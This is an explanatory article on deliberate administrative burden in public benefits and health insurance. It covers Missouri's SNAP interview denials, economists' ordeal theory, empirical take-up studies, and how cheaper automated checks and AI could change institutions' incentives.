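# Deliberate Administrative Burden Imposed with AI

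## What administrative burden is and when it is deliberate

Administrative burden is what a person must learn, do and endure to get something from an institution, such as a food benefit from a state agency or payment for an operation from a health insurer. An institution that pays only eligible people has to find out who they are, so some burden comes with almost any benefit. Burden also reduces the number of people who claim, so an institution with a budget to protect may want more of it than it needs to check eligibility. A burden is deliberate when an institution designs it to reduce claims or keeps it because it reduces them. Welfare offices imposed deliberate burdens through paper forms and waiting rooms long before they had much software. Computers now issue many of the demands and refusals that clerks once did, so administrative burden, an old topic in public administration, is now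 also a topic in AI governance.

### One application in Missouri

In January 2022 Mary Holmes, a Missouri woman with throat cancer and chronic lung disease, had to renew her benefits from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps), which the federal government funds and the states run. SNAP requires recertification, a repeated check, including an interview, that recipients are still eligible. Holmes had no internet access or reliable transport.

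The 2024 ruling in *Holmes v. Knodell*, a lawsuit she brought with others in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri, describes what happened next. She phoned the state three times in the first week of January to ask for a form and could not complete a call. On January 10 she paid a relative to drive her to a state office, where she handed in her application and asked for an interview on the spot. Staff told her that they were not doing interviews and that the department would call. The department called two days later, but nobody came on the line. When she called back the next day, 472 people were ahead of her, and she held for two hours. The day after that, 692 people were ahead of her, and she held for an hour and 37 minutes. Several other times the phone system ended her call at once because the queue was full. In the week of February 7 she received a notice that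 the department had denied her application because she had not completed the interview.

Holmes's denial was procedural, meaning it was based on a missed step and not on a finding that she was ineligible. The department's software denied any application that lacked an interview after 30 days, even if the applicant had tried to get one. In July 2023, more than half of the department's SNAP denials were for lack of an interview, and the phone system turned away 64,053 calls to the interview queue.

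In *Administrative Burden*, Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014) divided such burdens into three costs, and most later work has kept the division. Learning costs come from finding out that a program exists, whether one qualifies and how to apply. The federal waiver that governed Missouri's procedure gave Holmes a right to a face-to-face interview on request, but she would have had to know the waiver's terms to use it. Compliance costs come from meeting the rules, which for Holmes meant the paid ride and the hours on hold. Psychological costs are the stress, stigma and loss of autonomy that come with the process. Another plaintiff, Andrew Dallas, who wrote "I hope I got everything right" on one of his SNAP forms, has epilepsy, and stress or a skipped meal can bring on his seizures.

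Researchers look for the effect of these costs in take-up, the share of eligible people who receive a benefit. Moynihan and colleagues collected estimates that put take-up close to 100% for Social Security and Medicare, which nearly all older Americans get, but at about two-thirds for SNAP and 30% to 60% for unemployment insurance. Burden does not explain the whole gap, since some people do not want the benefit. Still, 43% of the people eligible for a large tax credit for low-paid workers had never heard of it, and 40% of eligible people not receiving SNAP cited the paperwork. The evidence is strongest for compliance costs. Helping people fill in the form raised SNAP applications by almost 80% compared with only telling them they qualified. Letters meant to reduce the stigma of the tax credit had no such effect, though psychological costs are hard to separate from the paperwork that causes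 them.

Administrative burden is easily confused with "red tape" and "sludge". Scholars use "red tape" for rules with no legitimate purpose, whereas a burden may have one. "Sludge" comes from the economist Richard Thaler, who helped to popularize the "nudge", a change in how a choice is presented that makes a good option easier without removing any options. In *Nudge, not sludge* (2018), Thaler used "sludge" for nudging toward bad ends, and he told Quartz that it has two marks, "Friction and bad intentions". Missouri's phone queue was a burden regardless of intent, but it was sludge in Thaler's sense only if somebody meant it to keep people out.

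### Policy by quieter means

Holmes could lose her SNAP benefits without any change to the law on who qualifies. In 1984 the political scientist Michael Lipsky named this kind of loss "bureaucratic disentitlement": public authorities reduce what they owe to beneficiaries through obscure actions, or by failing to act, in "the hidden recesses of routine or obscure decision making". The entitlement remains in law, so no one has to defend an open cut to it.

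Blasi's *Litigation Strategies for Addressing Bureaucratic Disentitlement* (1987–88) applies Lipsky's idea to General Relief, the last-resort welfare program of Los Angeles County. Gary Blasi was a legal aid lawyer on the team suing the county. Homeless applicants were supposed to get hotel vouchers while they waited for a decision, but offices turned away hundreds who had no birth certificate or driver's license. Welfare workers told the lawyers' interviewers that offices enforced the rule more strictly when demand rose and less strictly when it fell. In December 1983 a court barred the county from withholding shelter on this ground. Eight days before the order, the lawyers surveyed the voucher hotels by telephone and found 206 vacancies. In the first week of January they found fewer than twelve. These counts come from advocates in the case, and winter weather may have filled some of the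 rooms, but the speed of the change suggests that the document rule had kept many people out of shelter.

In *Administrative Burden: Policymaking by Other Means*, Herd and Moynihan (2018) extended the idea beyond welfare to voting, abortion, immigration and taxes. They argue that legislators publicly debate how generous a benefit should be and who may have it, but leave the length of the form and the documents it requires to administrators, because these details seem dull and technical. A politician who wants a smaller program, but lacks the votes to cut it or the nerve to call for cuts, can shrink it somewhat by changing the form.

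Governments can reduce administrative burden as quietly as they increase it. Moynihan and colleagues studied Wisconsin's Medicaid program, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, under three governors. Tommy Thompson, a Republican who wanted work to pay better than welfare, and later Jim Doyle introduced shorter forms and applications by phone or online. Doyle also automatically enrolled, on one occasion, people who appeared eligible from state data. Enrollment rose, with little public debate. Scott Walker then introduced a fee for processing renewals and doubled the waiting period, from six months to a year, for people who had missed a premium. The researchers inferred that the changes were deliberate because they matched each governor's stated aims. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because Thompson dropped a test of applicants' assets only when the Clinton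 administration required it, and Walker made renewal automatic for some groups.

### Why an institution would want a burden

Saving money is the most obvious motive for deliberate burden. An agency that loses claimants to its procedures can cut spending without a legislature having to vote for the cut and take the blame. Los Angeles County introduced a computer system that ended General Relief cases with no human decision, and officials expected it to reduce payments by nearly $10 million. They also expected 75% to 80% of the people it cut off to reapply immediately. Presumably, much of the saving was to come from payments those people missed while getting back on the program.

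Beliefs about who deserves help are another motive for imposing burdens. Programs for the poor tend to be unpopular because many voters regard the recipients as undeserving, and the programs' procedures often reflect that view. Welfare applicants have had to give fingerprints, and some states have tried to require drug tests, which people otherwise face when the police suspect them of a crime. Fingerprinting reduces the number of people who finish a food stamp application. An official who thinks the people who give up did not need the help would consider this a success. Economists have a more careful version of this idea, in which a hurdle separates needy applicants from others.

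Institutions most often justify administrative burdens as a guard against fraud, which can be a good reason. Herd and Moynihan weigh the fraudulent claims a check stops against the eligible people it drives away. A check that drives away one eligible person for each fraudulent claim it stops might be worth having, but if it drives away ten or a hundred, most people would look for another method. When a burden has no real connection with its stated aim, Herd and Moynihan conclude that limiting access is the tacit goal. That doesn't always follow, because officials can sincerely believe in a useless check, so proving intent takes more evidence.

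An institution may also simply want someone else to do the work. Doyle's administration required workers to document that they had no access to insurance through an employer. It later got the same information from a private database, which moved the work from the claimant to the state. In Missouri, the department calculated that it needed about 400 staff doing only SNAP interview calls to meet the industry standard of answering 80% of calls within two minutes. It had between 200 and 300, who also had other duties. Callers like Holmes made up for the shortage with their own time.

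### Designed, kept, or chosen by nobody

Los Angeles is one of the clearest examples of a designed burden in the literature. In 1984 the official in charge of assistance payments told a coalition on homelessness that the application process "was designed to be rough" and exclusionary. Officials rarely admit this, and the claim may instead come from a rival. In August 2020, when Florida was the slowest state at processing unemployment claims, Governor Ron DeSantis said that whoever built its online claims system had wanted as many "pointless roadblocks" as possible, so that people would give up. KPBS's *Gov. Says Florida's Unemployment System Was Designed To Create 'Pointless Roadblocks'* (2020) also reported that the office of Rick Scott, the previous governor, called the charge "obviously false". The alleged aim was to keep down the unemployment taxes that businesses pay, and Fox News cited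 a Politico estimate of $2.3 billion in savings between 2011 and 2020. But DeSantis was not sure that Scott had intended the result, and a state senator testified that an audit of the system was already on DeSantis's desk when he took office in 2019, which would mean that his administration kept the system despite having the audit.

People can deliberately keep a burden in place even if it wasn't created deliberately. Herd and Moynihan give the example of American tax filing. The tax authority already holds the income data for an estimated 40% of taxpayers and could send them a completed return to confirm. Intuit, which sells tax software, spent $13 million on federal lobbying against such plans. Anti-tax campaigners also opposed them because they believed a painful process turns people against taxes.

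Missouri is harder to classify. A year after the ruling in Holmes's case, callers to the interview line still waited almost 50 minutes on average, and 48% of applications failed solely because no interview had taken place, according to *Federal Court Orders Missouri to Take Remedial Action to Improve SNAP Program* (2025) by NCLEJ, the legal nonprofit that represented the plaintiffs. The department certainly knew about the burden, but it is less clear whether it kept the burden because it reduced claims. The federal government paid the whole cost of SNAP benefits, so Missouri saved nothing on benefits by turning people away, but the state did pay up to half the cost of running the program, including call center staff. A wish to save money on staff explains the record at least as well as hostility to claimants, and that wish alone would not make the burden deliberate under the definition used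 here.

Some burdens are not deliberate. The Obama administration wanted people to buy insurance through the federal exchange set up under the Affordable Care Act, but the exchange's disastrous launch kept them from doing so. Herd and Moynihan attribute this to low administrative capacity. Under the same law, the Trump administration later shortened enrollment periods and cut advertising to hold enrollment down. Someone trying to sign up might have found it hard to tell the accidental burden from the deliberate one.

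Many burdens have no single author. *The Political Economy of Administrative Burdens* (Peeters, 2020) sorts their origins by how far they are intended and by whether they lie in formal procedure or informal habit, and argues that they often grow out of ingrained structures and patterns of behavior in public administration. Holmes's denial fits this account. Federal rules required an interview, a waiver let the state tell applicants to phone in for it, managers capped the queue, and the software applied a 30-day deadline. No official needed to decide that a woman with throat cancer should lose her food benefits. But this argument can excuse too much, because once the people in charge can see what their separate rules do in combination, leaving them in place is a choice.

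New burdens sometimes come with an expansion of benefits. In 2023, Georgia extended Medicaid to some adults below the poverty line, on condition that they report work or similar activity. This widened access, but few people enrolled. Two years later, Georgetown CCF's *Tracking Georgia Implementation of H.R. 1 Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements* put enrollment at only 8,000. The Current GA (2025) reported that the program covered 2% of eligible people in 2024 and around 8% at the end of 2025. Luke Seaborn, a mechanic the governor had featured in a promotional video, lost his coverage more than once. An expansion may be politically possible only with a burden of this kind, and the same politicians can want both.

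### What counts as AI here

Only some of the software that matters for this subject is AI in the current sense. Automated rules apply a fixed condition to every case, like Missouri's 30-day denial or the Los Angeles system of the 1980s. They learn nothing from data, but they can end a person's benefits without an official looking at the file, and they have been in use long enough to leave a long record. Agencies and insurers use risk scores, which are numbers from a statistical model, to choose whom to investigate. The reason for a particular score may be hard to state, unlike the 30-day rule.

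Language models, the technology behind current chatbots, can read documents, write letters and hold conversations, so they can handle material that once needed a clerk, such as a doctor's note or a claimant's explanation of a gap in earnings. Missouri's website had a much simpler chatbot in 2023, which could book telephone appointments, but only fifteen an hour were available for the entire state. When Denise Davis, another of the plaintiffs, twice tried to get her interview done through the department's chat, it sent her back to the call center.

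Claimants can use language models too. Matt Webb, who works on AI agents for the British government, suggested in *Using administrative burden to assess new feature ideas* that an agent might one day take on a person's learning, compliance and even psychological costs, though he called this a moonshot.

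## How an ordeal sorts applicants, and whom it deters

Software that did a claimant's paperwork would also weaken one of the main arguments for requiring it. Some economists think the time and effort of claiming can be useful, because they deter people who would gain little from the benefit. They call such a requirement an ordeal, meaning a condition of getting the benefit that gives nothing to anyone else, such as an afternoon in a queue. An ordeal is a deliberate burden under the definition used here, since the institution wants fewer claims, but the aim is to spend the money on the people who gain most from it.

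### The impostor problem

Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, consider a government that wants to move money from a person who can earn a high wage to a person who can't. The government can observe income but not wages or effort, so it sets an income limit, taxes whoever earns more and pays whoever earns less. The high-wage person may then work less to get under the limit and collect the payment. Nichols and Zeckhauser call this person an impostor, although such a person need not break any rule.

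The scheme works only if the high-wage person prefers not to claim, which requires U(y − T, y/w) > U(Y + T, Y/w). Here U is the person's utility, which rises with consumption and falls with effort, w is the wage, T is both the tax and the payment, Y is the income limit, and y is what the person would choose to earn while paying the tax. The left side is the person's utility from paying the tax, and the right side is the utility from claiming as an impostor. A larger T lowers the left side and raises the right, so the risk of impostors limits how much the government can give the person it wants to help.

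The government can raise that cap by making the claimant's position less attractive. Suppose it sets the income limit slightly below what the low-wage person would have chosen to earn. Earning slightly less than their preferred amount barely hurts that person. The impostor, who would like to earn far more than the limit allows, loses much more from the same reduction. In the economists' numerical example, the tighter limit lets the payment rise from 1.25 to 1.575 units, which leaves the low-wage person better off overall. However, the payment alone raises the sum of the two people's utilities from 7.131 to 7.237, and the tighter limit adds only another 0.011.

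Benefits in kind can also sort applicants. If a government replaces $2,000 of a $5,000 cash grant with plain housing that poor recipients would have rented anyway, those recipients lose nothing. A claimant with hidden income, who would have rented something better, values the housing at less than $2,000 and so has less reason to apply.

An ordeal is the extreme case, a restriction that does nothing but burden the applicant. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine two people eligible for welfare, one of whom would gain 100 units from a benefit and the other 10. An ordeal that makes each of them 11 units worse off leaves the first with a gain of 89 and deters the second. They suggest that the "demeaning qualification tests and tedious administrative procedures" of many programs might serve this purpose. The person deterred is also eligible, and would have been slightly better off with the benefit.

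An ordeal can sort two people this way only if the benefit is worth more to the intended recipient, as in the example, or the ordeal is harder on the other person. It works best when both are true. Medicaid at the time would pay for some care only in a hospital. Nichols and Zeckhauser defended this rule by arguing that very sick patients would mostly choose a hospital anyway, though President Reagan had it waived for a girl with viral encephalitis who preferred to be at home. Nichols and Zeckhauser also thought that making welfare recipients do menial work might be a small burden for people with few alternatives and deter people with undeclared earnings. But they conceded that any workable set of restrictions would let in some impostors and deny benefits to some intended recipients, and they left the cost of running the restrictions out of their analysis.

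### When sorting is worth its cost

The people who get through an ordeal still bear its burden, so good sorting alone doesn't justify one. *Redistribution* (Finkelstein, 2025), a set of lecture slides for an MIT course, compares paying everyone with imposing an ordeal just heavy enough to deter low-value claimants. The ordeal is better if s × B is greater than u, where s is the share of low-value claimants, B is the cost of the benefit per person, and u is what the benefit is worth to a low-value claimant.

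Suppose the benefit in the example costs the public 40 units per person. If half the claimants value it at 10 units, paying everyone produces a net gain of 15 units per claimant, and imposing the ordeal produces 24.5. If only a tenth value it at 10 units, paying everyone produces 51 and the ordeal 44.1. With these numbers, the ordeal is worth imposing only when more than about a quarter of the claimants value the benefit at far less than it costs.

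That calculation assumes that the ordeal is equally burdensome for everyone. Suppose instead that it is five times as burdensome for the needier person. An ordeal that imposes a burden of 11 units on the other claimant now imposes 55 on the needier one, leaving a gain of 45 from a benefit that cost the public 40. The sorting is still perfect, and an official who looked only at who remained on the program would think the ordeal a success, although it would have destroyed more than half of the benefit's value. If the ordeal is more than ten times as burdensome for the needier person, that person gives up first.

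There are good reasons to expect such a difference. In *Scarcity* (2013), the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir argued that poverty imposes a "bandwidth tax", meaning that people preoccupied with this week's bills have less attention left for anything else, including a form that is worth a lot of money to them. Direct evidence is limited, as Finkelstein notes, although researchers who varied workers' paydays found that the workers got more done after they were paid. Illness and poor literacy also make applying harder. Two hours on hold were harder for Mary Holmes, the Missouri woman with throat cancer, than they would have been for a healthy caller, and a long form is harder for someone who reads badly or is reading in a second language.

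Even a queue, the standard example of an ordeal, can deter either the rich or the poor. Economists expected queues to put off the rich, who lose more in wages for each hour they wait. But Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2013) point out in *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting* that a poor family without savings or credit may have to eat less to make up for a lost day's pay. A richer family can also drive to an office that the poor family has to walk to.

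Henrik Kleven and Wojciech Kopczuk, in *Transfer Program Complexity and the Take-Up of Social Benefits* (2011), treat complexity as a by-product of checking eligibility, and much of the complexity that claimants face is of this kind rather than an ordeal in the economists' sense. Asking more questions and requiring more documents helps an agency tell eligible applicants from ineligible ones, which reduces wrongful awards, but it also makes applying harder, so more eligible people never apply. Kleven and Kopczuk count these people together with eligible applicants who are wrongly refused, since neither group gets the benefit. The agency must therefore trade off wrongful awards against missing eligible people, and the best program it can design may be complicated and have incomplete take-up.

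In Nichols and Zeckhauser's theory, the hassle of applying sorts applicants, regardless of what the form asks. In Kleven and Kopczuk's, the agency sorts applicants mostly by their answers, and the hassle is largely a side effect. An agency that could get the same answers from a database would therefore lose little under Kleven and Kopczuk's theory, but it would lose the sorting under Nichols and Zeckhauser's.

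### What happened when agencies added a hurdle

Alatas and colleagues tested an ordeal in 400 Indonesian villages in 2011, when the government was extending a program that pays very poor families between $67 and $250 a year for up to six years. In half the villages, officials visited every household on a list of those that looked poor, which village leaders could add to. They asked about some 30 items, such as the type of roof and whether the family owned a motorcycle, and enrolled households whose answers predicted very low consumption. In the other half, families who wanted the benefit had to travel to a registration site and wait their turn to answer the same questions. Officials then visited most of the families who passed, and about a third of those visited failed this second check.

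The researchers had surveyed families' consumption before anyone in the villages had heard of the program, so they knew who was really poor. Recipients in the villages where people had to apply consumed 21% less per head than recipients in the others, and the very poorest households were twice as likely to receive the benefit. Some of that advantage came from families the official list had missed, who could now apply. But recipients in the application villages were also poorer on average than those selected in a simulation, based on the researchers' data, in which officials interviewed everybody. Families who looked poor on the asset test but were actually better off tended not to apply.

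The ordeal's drawback was that only about 60% of the very poorest households applied. Making the ordeal harder didn't improve the sorting. In some villages, chosen at random, the researchers placed the registration site an average of 1.7 kilometers farther away. Applications fell by 17%, and the rich and the poor dropped out in roughly equal proportions. Requiring both spouses to come in person didn't help either.

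In the simplest theory, a longer trip should always do more to separate poorer families from better-off ones. A family applies if the benefit, multiplied by its chance of passing the test, is worth more than the wages it loses by going. Poorer families have a better chance and lose less in wages, so there is some income above which nobody applies, and a longer trip lowers it. Real families also differ in ways unrelated to income, such as whether the day is convenient. The researchers' estimates suggest that most better-off families stayed at home because they expected to fail the test, and that even a short trip was enough to deter them. Among the families still willing to come, a slightly longer trip mostly deterred those for whom it was inconvenient. The researchers calculated that waiting times would have to triple, to nine hours or more, before the sorting improved noticeably. In an earlier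 pilot with very long waits, villagers got around them by assigning each other times to come back.

The short trip worked because officials then checked whether applicants qualified, and because facilitators had gone to each village to explain whom the program was for and what the officials would ask. Most people who face a hurdle elsewhere get no such explanation.

The U.S. Social Security Administration, which runs disability benefits, closed 125 of its roughly 1,230 field offices between 2000 and 2014. In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that lost theirs later. They found that closures reduced applications in the surrounding areas by 10% and the number of people receiving disability benefits by 16%. Since the number of recipients fell by a larger percentage than applications, the people deterred must have been more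 likely than the average applicant to qualify. The effects were largest for people with little education and with moderately severe conditions. The nearest open office was only about ten minutes farther by car, and Deshpande and Li attribute more of the fall to crowding at the remaining offices than to the longer journey.

An even smaller hurdle had a larger effect in health insurance. Mark Shepard and Myles Wagner studied a program that stopped enrolling people automatically and added one step. Enrollment fell by 33%, Finkelstein reports, and the people who dropped out were disproportionately young, healthy and economically disadvantaged. Many of them probably did value the insurance less, so by Nichols and Zeckhauser's reasoning the step sorted people correctly. But people who place a low value on health insurance tend to be healthy, and healthy people cost little to insure. Excluding them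 saves little money and leaves a sicker, more expensive group behind. In *The Role of Behavioral Frictions in Health Insurance Marketplace Enrollment and Risk*, Domurat, Menashe and Yin varied the letters sent to 87,000 households in California's insurance marketplace. Conversely, reminders of the enrollment deadline raised enrollment by 16% and lowered enrollees' average spending risk by 5.1%.

Work requirements, which Nichols and Zeckhauser offered as a possible sorting device, have sorted people badly in SNAP. A rule that Congress introduced in 1996 limited adults under 50 without children to three months of SNAP in any three years unless they were exempt or worked, trained or volunteered for 80 hours a month. The federal government suspended the rule after the 2008 financial crisis, and it returned county by county during the 2010s. *Screening Out the Needy* (Cai, Kim and Leung, 2026)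 compared childless people aged 45 to 49 with people aged 50 to 55, who were exempt, in counties in five states where the rule had or had not returned. The rule reduced participation by 4.4 percentage points, or 7%, without raising employment or earnings. The people it removed were poorer than those who stayed and no less likely to have a job. Congress expanded the requirements in July 2025, and its budget office projects that this will reduce participation by 2.4 million people in an average month over the next decade.

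### What happened when someone removed one

Trials that make claiming easier can reveal who had been staying away. *Take-Up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019) reports a trial with about 30,000 Pennsylvanians aged 60 or over who were on Medicaid, and so probably eligible for SNAP, but were not receiving it. The average benefit for people like them was around $1,500 a year. A third heard nothing. Another third got a letter saying they probably qualified, with a number to call, and a follow-up postcard. The last third got nearly the same letter with the number of a nonprofit, whose staff filled in the application with them over the phone and helped them gather the documents.

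Nine months later, 6% of the people who got neither the letter nor help had enrolled, against 11% of those who got only the letter and 18% of those who got both. The letter cost about $20 for each extra person enrolled, and the letter with help about $60. About 75% of applications were approved in every group, so the extra applicants were about as likely to be eligible as the people who would have applied anyway. For these people, at least, the hurdle had not been keeping out large numbers of ineligible claimants.

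The people who enrolled because of a letter were less needy than those who enrolled unprompted. They qualified for smaller benefits, had fewer hospital visits and chronic illnesses, and were more likely to be white and to speak English as their main language. This fits the classical theory that ordeals deter the people who need a benefit least. But about 70% of those who got a letter never called, and by the same measures they were needier than those who did. So the trial is good evidence about people who respond to a letter, but it can't show who would enroll if the hurdle were removed.

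An earlier trial had suggested the opposite. Saurabh Bhargava and Day Manoli varied the notices sent to 35,000 Californians about a tax credit they seemed to be owed but had not claimed. A simpler notice and worksheet raised the response rate from 14% to 23%, and complexity put off the poorest people most, according to Finkelstein. All of these people had already filed a tax return. When other researchers later tried similar nudges on 1.5 million people who had not filed one, almost none of the letters made any difference.

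Charlie Rafkin, Adam Solomon and Evan Soltas instead compared people who receive benefits with people on similar current incomes who don't, using an American survey that followed the same families from 1997 to 2019. Income in a single year is a poor guide to need, because someone between two good jobs can have the same income that year as someone who has been poor for decades. Recipients of a given benefit ranked about 15 percentiles lower in consumption than nonrecipients, a gap of roughly $7,500 to $14,000 per person per year. The pattern held among people who appeared to be eligible.

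This is the best evidence that relying on people to apply selects the needier ones, and it probably understates the gap in need between recipients and non-recipients, since benefits raise what recipients can consume. It shows much less about burden, because people who are temporarily short of money may not bother with a benefit even if the form is easy, and an average difference between people inside and outside a program doesn't show whom another page of questions would deter.

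### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement arises because the hurdles differ. Travelling to a nearby site takes time, which the Indonesian poor could mostly spare. Completing a complicated worksheet takes reading skill, and meeting a work requirement takes a job or proof of one. There is no reason to expect all three to be hardest for the same people.

The studies also cover different stages of the process. A first small hurdle may deter people who barely want the benefit, while a second may deter people with practical problems, such as a late bus. Research by Derek Wu and Bruce Meyer, which Finkelstein summarizes, found that when Indiana replaced face-to-face casework with phone and online systems, the change screened out less needy applicants but removed needier existing recipients. Unrath estimates that the quarterly reports SNAP once required deterred better-off recipients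 most but cost more to administer than the better targeting saved.

Knowing who stopped applying is not enough to tell whether a hurdle did good or harm. Suppose a form gets a page longer and some people stop applying. If they judged correctly what the benefit was worth to them, they were already nearly indifferent about applying, so they lose almost nothing, while the state saves the whole cost of their benefit. The main loss falls on the people who still apply and have to fill in the extra page. By this reasoning, a hurdle can raise overall welfare even if the people it drives away are poor.

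The reasoning fails if people underestimate what they would get, and Finkelstein and Notowidigdo think that many of the older Pennsylvanians did. The time it takes to apply could not explain why they had not enrolled. Explaining their behavior without a mistake would require a further cost of applying of around $3,000, which is implausible for a form and a phone interview. The estimates also suggest that needier people underestimated by more. If so, the letters would have done considerably more good if they had reached needier people, but because of the larger mistakes, not need alone.

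Cai and colleagues object more simply that some people cannot meet a work requirement, or cannot document that they have met it, however well they understand what they stand to lose. These people don't choose to leave, so they lose the whole benefit, minus whatever trouble they had gone through to get it. If only the hassle to those who remain counts, SNAP work requirements cost recipients $1.27 for every dollar the government saves. Adding the losses of those who leave raises the figure to $2.19. The amounts depend on assumptions about how people value the benefit, but counting those who leave roughly doubles the loss under all the assumptions the researchers tried.

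*Identifying Inattention and Active Choice in Incomplete Social Assistance Takeup* (2025) compares two policies for raising take-up of WIC, the American nutrition program for mothers and young children. One enrolled more people, but the other produced more welfare per dollar because the people it attracted valued the benefit more. A rise or fall in claims is therefore not enough to judge a burden.

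Most of these studies also look at one program at a time, a limitation that Kleinman (2026) sees across the economics of take-up. Cholli and Wu (2026) find in *Multiple Program Participation in the Safety Net* that half of the people in the American safety net receive benefits from two or more programs. For these people, a form that would be a small nuisance by itself may be the fourth they have filled out that month.

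### Whether everyone eligible should claim

A disagreement about what take-up ought to be underlies the empirical dispute. Some scholars regard a benefit as an entitlement, so they think the right rate is 100% and every hurdle that lowers it is a fault. Herd and Moynihan (2023), in *Fewer Burdens but Greater Inequality*, argue that burdens undermine the redistribution that social benefits are meant to achieve, sometimes significantly. The legislature has already decided who should receive the money, and a form that keeps some of those people from getting it changes that decision. Moynihan, in *Can We Automate the Safety Net?*, describes eligible people dropping out at every step because they miss a deadline, lose a document or misread a rule, and sees promise in automatic enrollment.

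Many public finance economists start from the fact that a government can already redistribute by income through taxes. A separate program is therefore worth its administrative costs only if it reaches needy people whom a tax schedule can't identify. If everyone below an income limit claims, the program does much the same thing as a tax cut but costs more to run. With a fixed budget, money that goes to people who barely want it also leaves less for others.

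The two sides disagree about what an eligibility rule is. If an income limit is a promise, everyone under it has an equal claim, and the person in Nichols and Zeckhauser's example who gains only 10 units deserves aid as much as the one who gains 100. If the limit is a rough marker of need, the people under it will differ a great deal in how much they need help, and it makes sense to look for a way to tell them apart. American housing aid reached about 21% of eligible households in 2015, mainly because there was not enough of it. Some households had to go without, and an ordeal might have chosen among them better than a lottery. SNAP is much closer to a promise because it pays everyone who qualifies.

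The evidence does not fully support either defenders or critics of ordeals. Work requirements in SNAP and the closure of disability offices fail by the economists' own standard, since they drove out people who were poorer or more likely to qualify. But automatic enrollment in Indonesia reached fewer of the poorest than a system that made people travel and wait to apply. Automatic enrollment depends on accurate records, so a government with poor records may find more of the needy by asking them to apply.

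Even an ordeal that sorts well can be wrong for other reasons. In health care, a long wait to see a specialist may deter trivial requests, but it does so by leaving people in pain. Eyal and Herlitz (2020) point out in *Symposium*, an introduction to a set of articles on the ethics of ordeals, that the burden often falls on someone other than the patient, such as the daughter who has to drive a parent to a remote clinic. One contributor, the philosopher Julie Rose, objects that people have unequal amounts of free time, and that an institution can measure and refund a fee far more easily than a lost afternoon. Another, Daniel Hausman, defends ordeals in health care because the usual alternative is to charge patients, which deters the poor more.

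Eyal and Herlitz also consider a bluff, in which a clinic tells a patient that the wait is six months and, if the patient agrees, offers an appointment at once. Agreeing already shows how much the patient wants the appointment, so the clinic would learn nothing more from the wait itself. The trick would stop working as soon as patients learned of it, so a public body that has to publish its rules could not use it. Zeckhauser's later advice, in the same set of articles, was that an institution should impose the smallest burden that produces the sorting it wants. In the Indonesian villages, that was a short trip and a wait, and the extra distance did not improve the sorting.

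## What changes when a check costs almost nothing

Institutions used to have a practical reason to limit their checks, because an employee had to open each envelope, read the pay slip, phone about any missing page and record the result. An agency that asked for twice as many reports needed more staff to read them, so a politician who wanted to use paperwork to shrink a program had to fund the extra staff. Software that reads documents and writes letters removes much of that expense. Whether burdens grow as a result depends on how much the expense was limiting them.

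A check saves the institution money when d × b exceeds k, where d is the share of people who drop out because of the check, b is the payments saved per dropout, and k is the cost of processing the check for one person. If a benefit pays $1,200 a year and a check costs $60 per person, the check must remove more than 5% of recipients to save money. If it costs $1, it only has to remove more than one in 1,200. The rule doesn't account for whether the people who leave are eligible, or for the burden on those who stay.

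### California's quarterly reports

Until October 2013, most California households on SNAP had to report their income every three months. Since then they have reported every six months, alternating between a two-page form and a full recertification. Unrath followed the enrollment of 16 million Californians who received SNAP between 2005 and 2023 and matched adults to their wage records from 2012 onward.

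Households left the program mostly when a report was due. In an ordinary month 2.1% of eligible households and 5.3% of ineligible ones left, compared with 11.6% and 32.5% in a reporting month. The reports were selective, since ineligible households were almost three times as likely to leave as eligible ones, and households with higher earnings or smaller benefits left more often than poorer ones. But most households on the program are eligible, so two eligible households left in a reporting month for every ineligible one.

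Unrath measured the effect of the quarterly report by comparing households that joined in June and July 2013, which still had to file one, with households that joined in August and September, which did not. After six months, 78.3% of the earlier group and 87% of the later group were still enrolled. Dropping the report raised the share still enrolled by 10 percentage points among the households least likely to go short of food and by 7 points among the others, which made targeting worse.

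Unrath's case for dropping the report anyway rests on what it cost to run. Unrath assumes that each report cost the public $50 to process and the household about $20 in time. In the same calculation, the report reduced benefit payments by about $70 per household over the following three months. In the terms of the rule, d × b was about $70 and k about $50, so the report saved a little public money. Unrath judges the report by its effect on welfare, using the marginal value of public funds, which divides what a change is worth to recipients by its net cost to the government. The ratio for dropping the report was 4.25, because recipients gained the extra benefits and the time, while the government recovered most of the cost of the benefits by not processing forms.

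That result depends heavily on the $50 processing cost. Unrath chose it as a cautious figure, and other studies imply $100 to $200 per report. At $100, the report cost the government more than it saved, and dropping it would have left both recipients and the budget better off. With the processing cost near zero and Unrath's other figures unchanged, the ratio falls from 4.25 to about 1.2, which is within the range for other ways of expanding SNAP. If software also filled in the form, eliminating the household's $20 cost, the ratio would be slightly below 1. Cheap processing would therefore remove most of the economic case against the quarterly report, although two eligible households would still leave SNAP for each ineligible one. The ratio also gives a dollar lost by a poor household the same weight as a dollar of public money, and someone who gave the household's dollar more weight would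 still want the report dropped.

### Prior authorization in Medicare's drug plans

Unlike in California, where the agency paid for most of the paperwork, in health insurance most of the cost falls on someone other than the insurer. Many insurers require prior authorization, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it, and a doctor's office usually has to fill in the request.

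Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, provides drug coverage through private plans. People on low incomes pay almost nothing for covered drugs, and Medicare randomly assigns them to a plan if they do not choose one. Similar patients can therefore end up in different plans, only one of which requires prior authorization for a certain drug. *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot, Burn and colleagues, 2024) used this random assignment, with records from 2007 to 2015, and found that the requirement reduced use of a drug by 26.9%. About half of the patients it deterred took another drug of the same type, and the other half took none. Across all drugs, prior authorization reduced spending by $96 per person per year and created about $10 in paperwork costs.

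The researchers could not observe the paperwork, so they took its cost from an industry survey. Each request cost $22.48, of which the doctor's office bore $18.53 and the insurer $3.95. At those shares, insurers bore less than $2 of the $10. Long before language models could read a doctor's note, d × b was already more than fifty times k for insurers.

If the paperwork became free, the net saving from the existing requirements would rise only slightly, from $86 to $96 per person. Brot and colleagues estimated that patients would have been willing to pay $56 per person per year for the drugs they went without if prior authorization deterred the people who valued the drugs least, and $207 if it deterred people at random. Both net savings fall between these two figures, so even with free paperwork, whether the requirements are good for patients would depend on which patients go without the drugs.

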